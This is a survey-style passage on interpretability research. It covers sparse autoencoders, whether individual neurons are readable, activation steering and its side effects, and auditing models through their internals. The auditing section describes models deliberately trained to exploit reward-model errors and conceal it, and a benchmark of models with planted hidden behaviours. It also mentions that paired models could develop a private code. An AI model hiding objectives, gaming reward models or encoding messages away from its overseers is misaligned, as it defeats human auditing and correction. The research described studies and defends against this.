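The first term, the reconstruction error, rewards the SAE for keeping whatever contributes a lot to the activation vector, whether or not later layers use it. The second term rewards it for having few active features with small values, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers usually fix the length of each feature's direction in W_dec at 1. Otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every feature's value and lengthening its direction to compensate. The TopK variant, which *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applies to a transformer trained on brain recordings, drops the penalty and instead keeps only the k largest features for each input, setting the rest to zero.

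Neither term measures readability, which researchers hope will emerge as a by-product. It did in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), which decomposed a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human rater who did not know which were features and which were neurons scored the features as much more interpretable.

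SAEs were weaker at reconstruction. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), Bushnaq estimated the effect of replacing a language model's activations at a single layer with the reconstruction from one of the best SAEs then available. The model's predictions typically became as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. A commenter, leogao, agreed but proposed also judging SAEs by whether one can state necessary and sufficient conditions for each feature to be active. An SAE can do well by that criterion while leaving out much of what the network computes with.

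### Splitting and absorption

The objective can also produce readable features that don't match the concepts a person would expect. In feature splitting, for example, a larger SAE replaces one feature with several narrower ones. Suppose a layer's activations are (1, 0.5) for poodles, (1, −0.5) for terriers and (0, 0) for the many pictures without a dog. With one feature, the SAE's error is lowest when it uses the direction (1, 0), which means "dog" and leaves a squared error of 0.25 for every dog. With two, it can use one direction for poodles and one for terriers, and reconstruct every picture's activations exactly.

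With a third feature, the SAE could have one for "dog" and one for each breed. Every dog would then activate two features, with values of 1 and 0.5, for a total of 1.5. With only the breed features, each dog would activate one, with a value of √1.25, or about 1.12. The penalty therefore favours an SAE with no feature for dogs in general. How finely an SAE divides dogs depends on how many features the researcher gave it, so we can't tell from this how many kinds of dog the network distinguishes.

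In absorption, a general feature remains but fails to activate on some inputs it should cover. Suppose a language model adds a direction u to its activations for every word that begins with "s", and another direction v for the word "snake". Both have length 1 and are at right angles, so "snake" produces u + v. An SAE with one feature for u and one for v gives each a value of 1 on "snake", for a total of 2. It does better if the second feature points along u + v, because that feature alone can then reconstruct "snake" perfectly. The first feature can stay at zero, which lowers the total to √2, or about 1.41.

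A person who looked at the passages that most activate the first feature would describe it as "words that begin with s". This description would be right nearly every time, but the feature would not activate on "snake". An automatic score averages over many inputs, so an exception like this barely lowers it and is easy to miss. Finding such exceptions requires a list of words that should activate the feature.

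### Random networks and random seeds

A description score also needs a null baseline. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap et al.) found that SAEs often score about as well on random transformers as on trained ones. This is probably because different words still produce different activations in a random transformer, so an SAE can find features that respond to a particular word, which are easy to describe. Such a feature is readable, but its score isn't evidence that the network learned anything.

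Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment with SAEs whose feature directions could barely move from their random starting points. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. This is more troubling than the result for random transformers because researchers who say that an SAE has found a feature usually mean the direction. The encoder can still learn to activate each feature only on the inputs that lie furthest along its direction, and those inputs may be similar enough to describe. In that case, a good score gives little reason to prefer a learned direction to an arbitrary one.

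If SAEs found a network's true features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should learn the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per SAE, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They found the same dependence on the seed in three language models and with several kinds of SAE. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty, even at the same level of sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE should be treated as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

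But the 30% figure counts every feature equally, and features differ greatly in importance. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature is to have a similar counterpart in a separately trained SAE. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually, and most responded to rare surface details of the text.

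Gerasimov and colleagues also built a synthetic model whose true features they knew. When a true feature occupied a subspace of several dimensions, different SAEs recovered the same subspace but divided it differently. For example, suppose a network stores the time of year as a point on a circle. One SAE might cover the circle with four features, each centred on the middle of a season, and another with four centred on the boundaries between seasons. The two SAEs would share no features, although both had recovered the circle. In terms of identifiability theory, the data determine the plane but not the axes within it. A researcher could fairly claim that the network represents the time of year in that plane, but not that it has a feature for spring.

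### The case for reading neurons directly

Researchers turned to SAEs because they thought neurons were unreadable. The best-known evidence came from the image classifier InceptionV1, in which Olah and colleagues found a neuron that responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, one of Olah's co-authors, rejected that interpretation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argued that the neurons of trained networks are mostly readable as they are, and that researchers had mistaken ordinary generalisation for superposition.

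Cammarata reports that 99 to 100% of last-layer neurons are easily interpretable in a version of InceptionV1 retrained with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data. In the original, Cammarata and colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in that layer. When Cammarata retrained the old architecture, its deep layers were still messy, so better tools can't account for the whole improvement. Cammarata's explanation is that flaws in the old design made the later layers overflow. Versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes were all broadly readable. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had several for specific kinds.

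*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026) reports that Cammarata now thinks the neuron for cats and cars detects V shapes. A fox's pointed face, a flame and the spreading jets of a fireboat all activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. Cammarata holds that the procedure Olah and colleagues used to generate images for the neuron added whiskers and fur because the training data contained so many cats and dogs. The flames and water jets are good evidence for the new description, since nobody would have predicted them from "cats and cars". But if it is right, V shapes of all kinds should activate the neuron, and cats photographed without a V shape should not. The description also has to explain the neuron's response to cat legs.

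Cammarata also rejects Olah and colleagues' example of superposition, in which the car signal is spread over dog neurons, and reports that no later neuron uses that combination. According to 高, the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and facing the camera, which helps to recognise both cars and dogs.

Cammarata also tested what happens when a network runs short of neurons. According to 高, Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The 10 neurons were readable but broader than the originals, whereas the superposition hypothesis might lead one to expect each to combine unrelated features. For example, a single neuron for curves and loops replaced ten that had each detected curves at a different angle. This is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it seems, because the hypothesis predicts sharing between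 features that are rarely active, and almost every photograph contains curves.

Cammarata's evidence for language models concerns neurons in the MLP blocks, the parts of a transformer that process each text position separately. Each neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata counts these two poles separately. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and Cammarata did not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. Cammarata uses the term "recursive generalisation" for the way offshoots develop. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

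Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, ran more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in November. Besides testing detection, they used a neuron's description to simulate its activity word by word. When they disabled the neuron and substituted the simulated values where it had been strongly active, they undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. This test is more demanding than a correlation because the description has to capture the part of the activity that affects the model's output. They could also use descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

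Unlike SAE features, neurons are parts of the network, so studying them also avoids the kind of reconstruction error Bushnaq measured. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those of SAEs, and used them to trace circuits.

### How many neurons, and on which texts

Some of the criticism concerns sparsity. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. Qwen3.6 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many specialised blocks. It also has one block that is always on, which Tigges and colleagues left unchanged. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) calculated that counting this block raises the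 share of neurons kept from about 8% to about 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers that share to 12% for the same loss.

inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 models need per token to stay within the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose with size in the three other families of ordinary, non-expert models as well. These measurements don't show that any neuron is hard to describe. They do suggest that a person who wanted to explain a single prediction of a large model would face hundreds of thousands of readable parts.

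The choice of texts also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that interpretability should help people anticipate a model's behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so descriptions that work on familiar text prove little. It proposes testing descriptions on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. This seems right, because readability by definition requires a description to predict activity on new inputs, but it is unclear how new those inputs should be.

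Even if every neuron were perfectly readable, part of a transformer would remain unexplained. Each block reads from and adds to a running vector called the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, arguing that the residual stream has a much greater need for compression and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If so, Cammarata could be right about the neurons, but researchers would still need SAEs or something like them for the residual stream.

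### One meaning or several

The share of readable neurons also depends on what counts as one meaning. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron can have one meaning or several, depending on where one draws the boundaries of a concept. They therefore group a neuron's activations into modes by which earlier neurons caused them and which later neurons they affected. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. But they describe a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. One could call this a second meaning or, since "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "-ado", an offshoot of the first.

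The count can change again when neurons are judged by what they do to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active both for a question about a password-cracking program, John the Ripper, and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases, even though the questions seem unrelated. An automatic description of what activates it doesn't mention the name. By this standard, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled.

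The number of neurons with a single job also depends on the threshold for counting a neuron as active. Cammarata reports that a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump, and that one for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. A lower threshold includes these weak responses, so fewer neurons count as having a single job. Cammarata regards the overall percentage as a rough guide and says that the exact number matters less than why things share a neuron.

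The share of neurons counted as interpretable depends on who judges them and by what standard. The human rater for *Towards Monosemanticity* gave the median neuron 0 out of 14, and GPT-4's descriptions succeeded for 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons. The rise to 90% reflects newer networks and better tools, but also a different standard, which judges each neuron's positive and negative poles separately and allows offshoots. Under that standard, a neuron that is positive for V shapes and negative for round ones has one description per pole, rather than two for the whole neuron.

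An ingenious judge can connect almost any two things, so "related" needs a null baseline. One could combine random pairs of neurons into artificial ones, each active whenever either member of its pair is, and mix these with real neurons for judges who don't know which is which. The 90% figure means little if the judges find one main function with related secondary ones in most of the artificial neurons, but it is strong evidence for Cammarata's view if they reject nearly all of them. Descriptions should also have a length limit, because a long enough list of examples will predict any neuron's activity.

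If the only goal is prediction, the neuron is readable as long as its description correctly predicts when it is active, whether "V shapes" is one meaning or many. Working backwards from the neuron to the picture is harder, because the neuron could be active for a fox or a fireboat. Telling them apart requires combining it with other neurons, which a narrower component would make unnecessary. SAEs were supposed to provide such components, but 高 reports Cammarata's finding that SAE features responded several times more broadly than the neurons they came from. This contradicts the original reason for using SAEs, though a broad feature may still do better than a neuron at separating the particular concepts someone wants to detect.

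## Selective control through steering

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. It is a demanding test of a readable feature. If a feature represents only the past tense, strengthening it should make the model write in the past tense without changing the topic or mood of the text.

### Adding a direction

The simplest method adds a fixed vector to the activations at one layer:

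h′ = h + αw

Here h is the activation vector, w is a direction of length 1, and α sets the strength. The later layers then run as usual. The direction w can come from the weights of a linear probe, an SAE's decoder, or the difference in means, which is the average activation vector for texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it.

With an SAE, she can instead set a feature to a chosen value c and decode the result. If the feature's natural value was zᵢ and its decoder direction is dᵢ, and she adds back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct, she gets

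h′ = h + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ

This also adds a direction, but the amount depends on the input.

Steering should change the target concept, and it is selective if it leaves other concepts unchanged. Two edits are disjoint if the effect of making both at once equals the sum of their separate effects, which lets people predict the effects of combinations they have not tried.

Steering edits can be disjoint, in that their effects add up, without being selective. Suppose that steering feature A raises the log-odds of four concepts by 1 each, where the log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), and steering feature B raises them by 2 each. Steering both raises all four by 3, so the effects add up exactly even though each edit changes every concept. This happens whenever later layers compute a concept's log-odds as a weighted sum u·h of the activations h, because adding vectors a and b then changes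 the sum by u·a + u·b, whatever the two directions are. Even random directions would pass this test, so additivity is mostly evidence that the network responds linearly, not that the steering directions are the right ones.

### Four concepts, steered one at a time

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller and colleagues asked whether good disentanglement scores predict selective steering. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, labelled for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). In some versions of the training data, the science domain was correlated with positive sentiment, with correlations of up to 1. They trained linear probes and SAEs on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The SAEs were of four kinds: ReLU SAEs, TopK SAEs, sparse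 shift autoencoders (SSAEs), and SpADE, which makes weaker assumptions about how concepts are arranged.

The probes had the highest MCC until the correlation reached about 0.9. SSAEs and TopK SAEs generally did best among the methods without labels, and the SSAEs' scores held steady even when science and positive sentiment always went together. All the SAEs scored well on DCI disentanglement and informativeness but poorly on completeness. Most features were informative about only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. When a probe was restricted to a few features, its performance generally levelled off at about ten.

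Given these scores, Mueller and colleagues expected steering to be selective. For each value, such as "science" or "past", they took the SAE feature that correlated with it most strongly and set it to five times its highest value in the training data. Probes on the model's last layer measured how the log-odds of every value changed. Let Δᵢⱼ be the change in value j when they steered the feature for value i. Then

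selectivity of feature i = |Δᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Δᵢⱼ|

independence of value i = |Δᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Δⱼᵢ|

where j runs over the values of the other concepts. For "science" the sums leave out news and fantasy, since making a text more scientific has to make it less of something else. A value is independent if it responds to its own feature and not to the features for other concepts.

Both ratios can exceed 1 because their denominators exclude the intended change. For example, if the target changes by 3 and everything else by a total of 2, selectivity is 1.5. Selectivity grows without limit as the side effects approach zero. The table gives the mean selectivity of each SAE's features, with the best feature's score in brackets.

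| SAE | Correlation in training data | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.36 (0.83) |

Steering generally moved the target in the right direction, but mean selectivity was below 0.5 in eight of the twelve cases. For a domain feature, the denominator of the score sums the changes in seven values of other concepts, so a feature that moved everything equally would score 1/7, or 0.14. A domain feature that scores 0.29 moves its target about twice as much as it moves the average unrelated value, but its side effects still add up to more than three times the intended change.

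The effects of steering two features were almost perfectly additive. The sum of the separate effects predicted the joint effect with an R² of 0.98 to 1.00, so interactions between features can't explain the poor selectivity. This result was almost inevitable for SSAEs, because Mueller and colleagues trained them on the last layer, where the linear probes also measured the effect. It is more informative for the other SAEs, because steering edited a middle layer and the remaining layers passed the edits on almost linearly.

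DCI disentanglement measures only what a feature predicts, which makes the gap between the scores and the steering results less surprising. Extra coordinates can also inflate the scores, and SAEs have many of them.

Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that their grammar produces much less varied text than SAEs normally see, and that they tested only four concepts, all categorical. They measured the effects of steering with probes and used generated text only as a rough check. In one example, they steered Gemma-2-2B towards science after the words "Once upon a time". With an SAE trained on uncorrelated data, the model wrote about a girl with a rare genetic disorder. With an SAE trained on data where scientific text was always positive, it wrote about a girl with a heart condition and also described her as brave.

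### Side effects among 67 behaviours

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured selectivity on a much longer list of behaviours. They steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B using differences in means, and a language model rated the answers for 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of steered and rated behaviours showed a significant side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random directions changed ratings by about 0.007 points.

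Some of these effects are not really faults of the method. A single pattern, ranging from initiative and detailed explanation to terseness, accounted for about 64% of the variation. Making an answer more thorough makes it less concise, so steering cannot be perfectly selective on a list that contains both. Perfect selectivity is a sensible standard only for concepts that can vary separately, such as tense and voice. Even so, about half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged after Ong and colleagues removed the dominant pattern.

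Researchers often check for side effects by comparing directions, assuming that steering towards one behaviour will affect another only if their directions are similar. This comparison explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, or 23% with the best of several refinements. Similarity is symmetric, so it can't capture cases where steering towards A affects B differently from how steering towards B affects A. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign. Similarity to the refusal direction also didn't usefully predict effects on refusal.

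Side effects are still partly predictable. Ong and colleagues used ordinary, unsteered text to learn how a change at one layer carries over to a later one, then applied probes for each behaviour to the predicted result. In 68% to 78% of cases, this method correctly predicted whether a major side effect would strengthen or weaken a behaviour.

### Detecting a concept and controlling it

The feature that best predicts a concept may be a poor one to steer with. The clearest evidence comes from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, who tested both abilities on 500 concepts. They took the concepts from the labels of public SAE features and generated 144 training examples for each. For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it was relevant to the user's instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic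 mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the overall score 0, so a model that only repeats the concept's name scores 0. The table shows averages over two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For detection, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
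| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning) | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen by labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA and LoReFT train a small number of added parameters and leave the model's original weights unchanged. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single direction jointly for detection and steering.

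The linear probe was among the best detectors but nearly useless for steering. Choosing SAE features by how well they detected the concept greatly improved detection but did not improve steering.

A good detector has to cancel out whatever else is mixed in with the concept, and adding its cancelling weights to the activations changes those other features too. Suppose a layer's two activations are (t + n, n), where t is tense and n is the topic. A probe with weights (1, −1) recovers t exactly, but adding (1, −1) to the activations raises t by 2 and lowers n by 1, so the topic changes as well. If both groups of training texts cover the same topics, the difference in means is (1, 0), which raises t and leaves n unchanged. This may partly explain why the difference in means steered better than the probe, though Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

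Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found a similar division among SAE features. They first listed the 20 tokens that each feature's decoder direction most promotes. A feature's input score is the share of the tokens that most activate it which are also on this list. For the output score, they strengthened the feature while the model continued a neutral phrase, and measured the rise in

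(1 − r/V) × p

where p is the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list, r is its rank and V is the size of the vocabulary.

One feature in Gemma-2-2B was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Weak steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another feature had an output score of 0.81 for "hair" and an input score of 0. Steering with it at the right strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. High input scores were typical in the first half of the network, and high output scores were typical in the last third. Few features had high scores on both.

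A model that predicts the next word has to raise the probability of "hair" just before the word appears, so a feature that does this should be active on the preceding words and will get a low input score. The feature may still detect something relevant to hair despite that low score.

Arad and colleagues then discarded features with low output scores and reported that SAE steering on AxBench improved two- to threefold over the published results. In their own runs, filtering produced smaller gains, raising the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer of Gemma-2-9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. The filtered averages also exclude every concept whose feature was discarded, whereas the scores for rival methods cover all concepts.

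Better labels may matter as much as output scores. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched SAE features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites, and kept the best matches. On several sites, these features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though generally less well than prompting. Leaving out the output score made little difference, so features chosen only for detecting a tag could often control it, at least among the best matches. However, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features most correlated with a behaviour are not the most effective set, and that adding closely related features can help.

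Choosing features for their effect on one concept does not make steering more selective, because those features may also affect other concepts. When Mueller and colleagues repeated their experiment with features chosen by their estimated influence on the last-layer probes, the effects were generally much larger, but selectivity was slightly lower.

### Following a feature's connections

Whether a feature controls a behaviour can also depend on the prompt. In *Circuits Updates*, an informal report from Anthropic, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) describe two features that both seem to mean "green". Both are active when someone asks one of the company's models for the colour of grass, and both promote words for green. Suppressing the first changes the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second has no effect on the answer. The second feature connects mainly to later features for hexadecimal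 colour codes, and suppressing it makes the model give the code for blue when asked for the hex value of green.

The researchers tested whether such connections help predict which feature will steer the model's answer. They assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. They then had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the candidates. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first.

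| Information given | Average rank of the right feature (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate the feature most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Activating texts, plus later features it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Random guessing would average 0.5, so the texts researchers usually use to describe a feature were almost no help here. This is partly by design, because the groups consisted of features that looked alike. Connections helped modestly. There were only ten groups, and Goel and colleagues present the work as preliminary.

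### Steering against prompting

AxBench scores only the concept, relevance and fluency, so it would not detect that a method had made a model worse at mathematics or easier to jailbreak. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested for such side effects with 15 measures, including tests of knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. They compared 23 methods, including SAEs, probes, prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning, on the same two Gemma-2 models.

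Some newer steering methods express the target concept more strongly than prompting does, but all of those that edit activations also had a larger average side effect. A-PSR, one of the strongest methods, raised the concept rating on Gemma-2-9B by 1.30 points out of 2, with an average loss of 0.12 across eleven rescaled measures of side effects. For methods with adjustable strength, side effects generally grew along with the intended effect. Methods that trained their directions on examples of the desired output tended to do better than those that took them from averages or SAEs.

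Side effects also grew in unfamiliar conditions. On Gemma-2-2B, steering with the difference in means raised the concept rating by 0.31 for English prompts and by the same amount, on average, for prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. But the loss of relevance to the instruction rose from 0.27 in English to 0.61 in the other languages. Measuring only the concept rating would have missed this difference.

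The ranking depends on how one weights the side effects, and it may not hold for current models, since both models date from 2024. As Jørgensen and Hansen point out, prompting also has an obvious advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions. That is a reason to use a prompt to get a certain behaviour. But controlling a network doesn't necessarily require understanding it, since prompting, the most effective method in these comparisons, requires no knowledge of the activations.

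### From controlling honesty to representing it

Researchers often treat successful steering as evidence of what a direction means. Suppose that adding a vector v to one layer makes a model's answers more honest. The argument that the model represents honesty there runs roughly as follows:

1. Adding v at this layer makes the model's answers more honest.
2. So changes along v have a causal effect on the honesty of its answers.
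3. If changes along a direction have a causal effect on some property of the answers, the model represents that property along that direction.
4. So the model represents honesty along v at this layer.

Good experiments can establish the first two steps, at least for the prompts and steering strength tested. Step 3 doesn't follow from them, because an intervention can change a behaviour without being how the system represents it, just as wine can make people more candid without being how their brains represent candour.

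Too many directions pass the test. If the later layers depend only on the first of a layer's two activations, then adding (1, 0), (1, 5) or (1, −5) has the same effect on every answer. By step 3, the model would represent honesty along all three. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this happens in practice. In two models and for five traits, adding a perpendicular component to a steering vector, or deriving the vector by a different method, produced vectors that behaved equivalently, even across varied prompts. The vectors steered the models reliably, but this could not show which of them, if any, represented the trait. The experiments did not test whether an added requirement such as sparsity would single one out.

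The direction may also represent a different concept from the one researchers think it does. Someone who steered Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness and measured only how much uncertainty it disclosed could easily conclude that she had found the direction for disclosing uncertainty. Similarly, a supposed honesty direction might reduce false claims by making the model more cautious, so that it makes fewer claims overall. Researchers can detect this kind of mistake only by measuring the other concepts, so selectivity matters for interpretation as well as for control.

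A strong edit can push activations to values that ordinary text never produces, as parasite features do. The edit may then work through a mechanism that the model never uses on its own.

A weaker conclusion does follow from steps 1 and 2, namely that the later layers respond to some component of v and that this response makes the answers more honest. To show that v represents honesty, a researcher also needs evidence about the unsteered model. Joshi and colleagues give "Is this the honesty feature?" as an example of a question that leaves its target implicit. Applying Harding's tests of information and use to v would make the question more precise. Steering along v should also change honesty without changing caution, length or tone. Even if v passed all these tests, rival directions would pass them too, so the researcher could claim only what v and its rivals have in common.

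## Usefulness for auditing

Steering starts from a concept that somebody has already chosen. In an audit, the investigator often doesn't know what to look for. She has to find out whether a model has properties that its users or developers would want to know about, and if possible why it has them. Access to a model's internals is useful for this if it helps her more than the best method that uses only the model's behaviour. If s is the chance that an audit succeeds,

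usefulness of internals = s(behaviour and internals) − s(behaviour alone)

where the investigator, the time and the budget are the same in both cases.

An interpretability method is useful for auditing only if it adds to what behavioural methods can find. An investigator can already question a model about itself, try thousands of prompts and read its written reasoning. If a probe reveals that a model flatters its users, but ten ordinary conversations would have revealed it too, examining the activations added nothing. Faithfulness is not enough either, since an accurate circuit for a harmless behaviour may be of no use to an auditor.

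### Misses and false alarms

Suppose a company audits 100 models, two of which have a hidden objective. An auditor who declares every model safe is right 98% of the time and misses both. Another auditor catches both but wrongly accuses ten of the other models, and so is right only 90% of the time. To compare them, let π be the share of models with the problem, m the share of these that an auditor misses, and f the share of sound models that an auditor accuses. If a miss costs C_m and a false alarm costs C_f, the average cost per model is

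π m C_m + (1 − π) f C_f

This is 0.02 C_m for the first auditor and 0.1 C_f for the second, so the second auditor is better whenever a miss is more than five times as bad as a false alarm. That seems likely if a miss puts a dangerous model into use and a false alarm leads to a few weeks of extra work.

False alarms also do harm. Staff who have investigated many of them may ignore the next one, and developers may retrain a model to remove a fault it never had. An auditing method should therefore report both how often it misses faults and how often it raises false alarms. Measuring the false alarm rate requires testing the method on sound models as well as faulty ones, for the same reason that a probe needs a null baseline.

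### A planted objective

To count what an audit missed, evaluators must know what there was to find. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden property, and other people or AI agents search for it. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained the best-known target, a variant of Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 3.5, to exploit the errors of reward models. A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers during training, in place of human judges.

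*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained in two stages. The model first read synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were innocuous, such as liking chocolate in recipes, and some were harmful, such as disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

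Marks and colleagues gave the model to four teams that did not know its objective. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model, and failed. The training data described the invented study, and the successful teams could search it. Because each team had either both kinds of access or neither, the result doesn't show what access to the internals contributed. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, earlier successes at this task depended crucially on the training data. In one experiment, AI agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the target model's own data and failed with one trained on text that left out the synthetic documents. The successful SAE may have been little more than a complicated way to search those documents.

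Testing on one target also can't show how well a method finds other kinds of fault. *AuditBench* (2026) has 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it does not disclose when asked. An AI agent investigated them with various sets of tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with behavioural tools that used other models to generate varied prompts for the target. Some tools that produced good evidence when tested alone did not improve the agent's audits. So a method can extract the right information and still fail the criterion because the investigator doesn't know when to use it or how to interpret the results.

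### Turning activations into sentences

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues designed natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to make activations easier to use. An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the one under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector h and writes a short text z about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the text and tries to produce the original vector. Training minimises the average squared error

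L = E[‖h − reconstruction from z‖²]

An NLA is an autoencoder like an SAE, but it represents activations with a passage of ordinary language instead of a list of features. The finished NLAs' reconstructions explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

This objective does not require the text to be true or even readable. The two models could develop a private code, for example by using sentence order to carry information. To discourage this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They then checked for a code by shuffling the points in each text, paraphrasing it or translating it into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so little of the information depends on the exact wording. This is good evidence that the reconstructor uses the text's ordinary meaning, but a text that helps with reconstruction can still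 contain false statements.

Some false statements are easy to identify. For example, an NLA given a passage about Korean historical records may mention a chronicle that the passage never names. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. Claims were more often true when they concerned general themes rather than details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring positions. Deleting a true claim usually harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to be a reliable test of any single claim.

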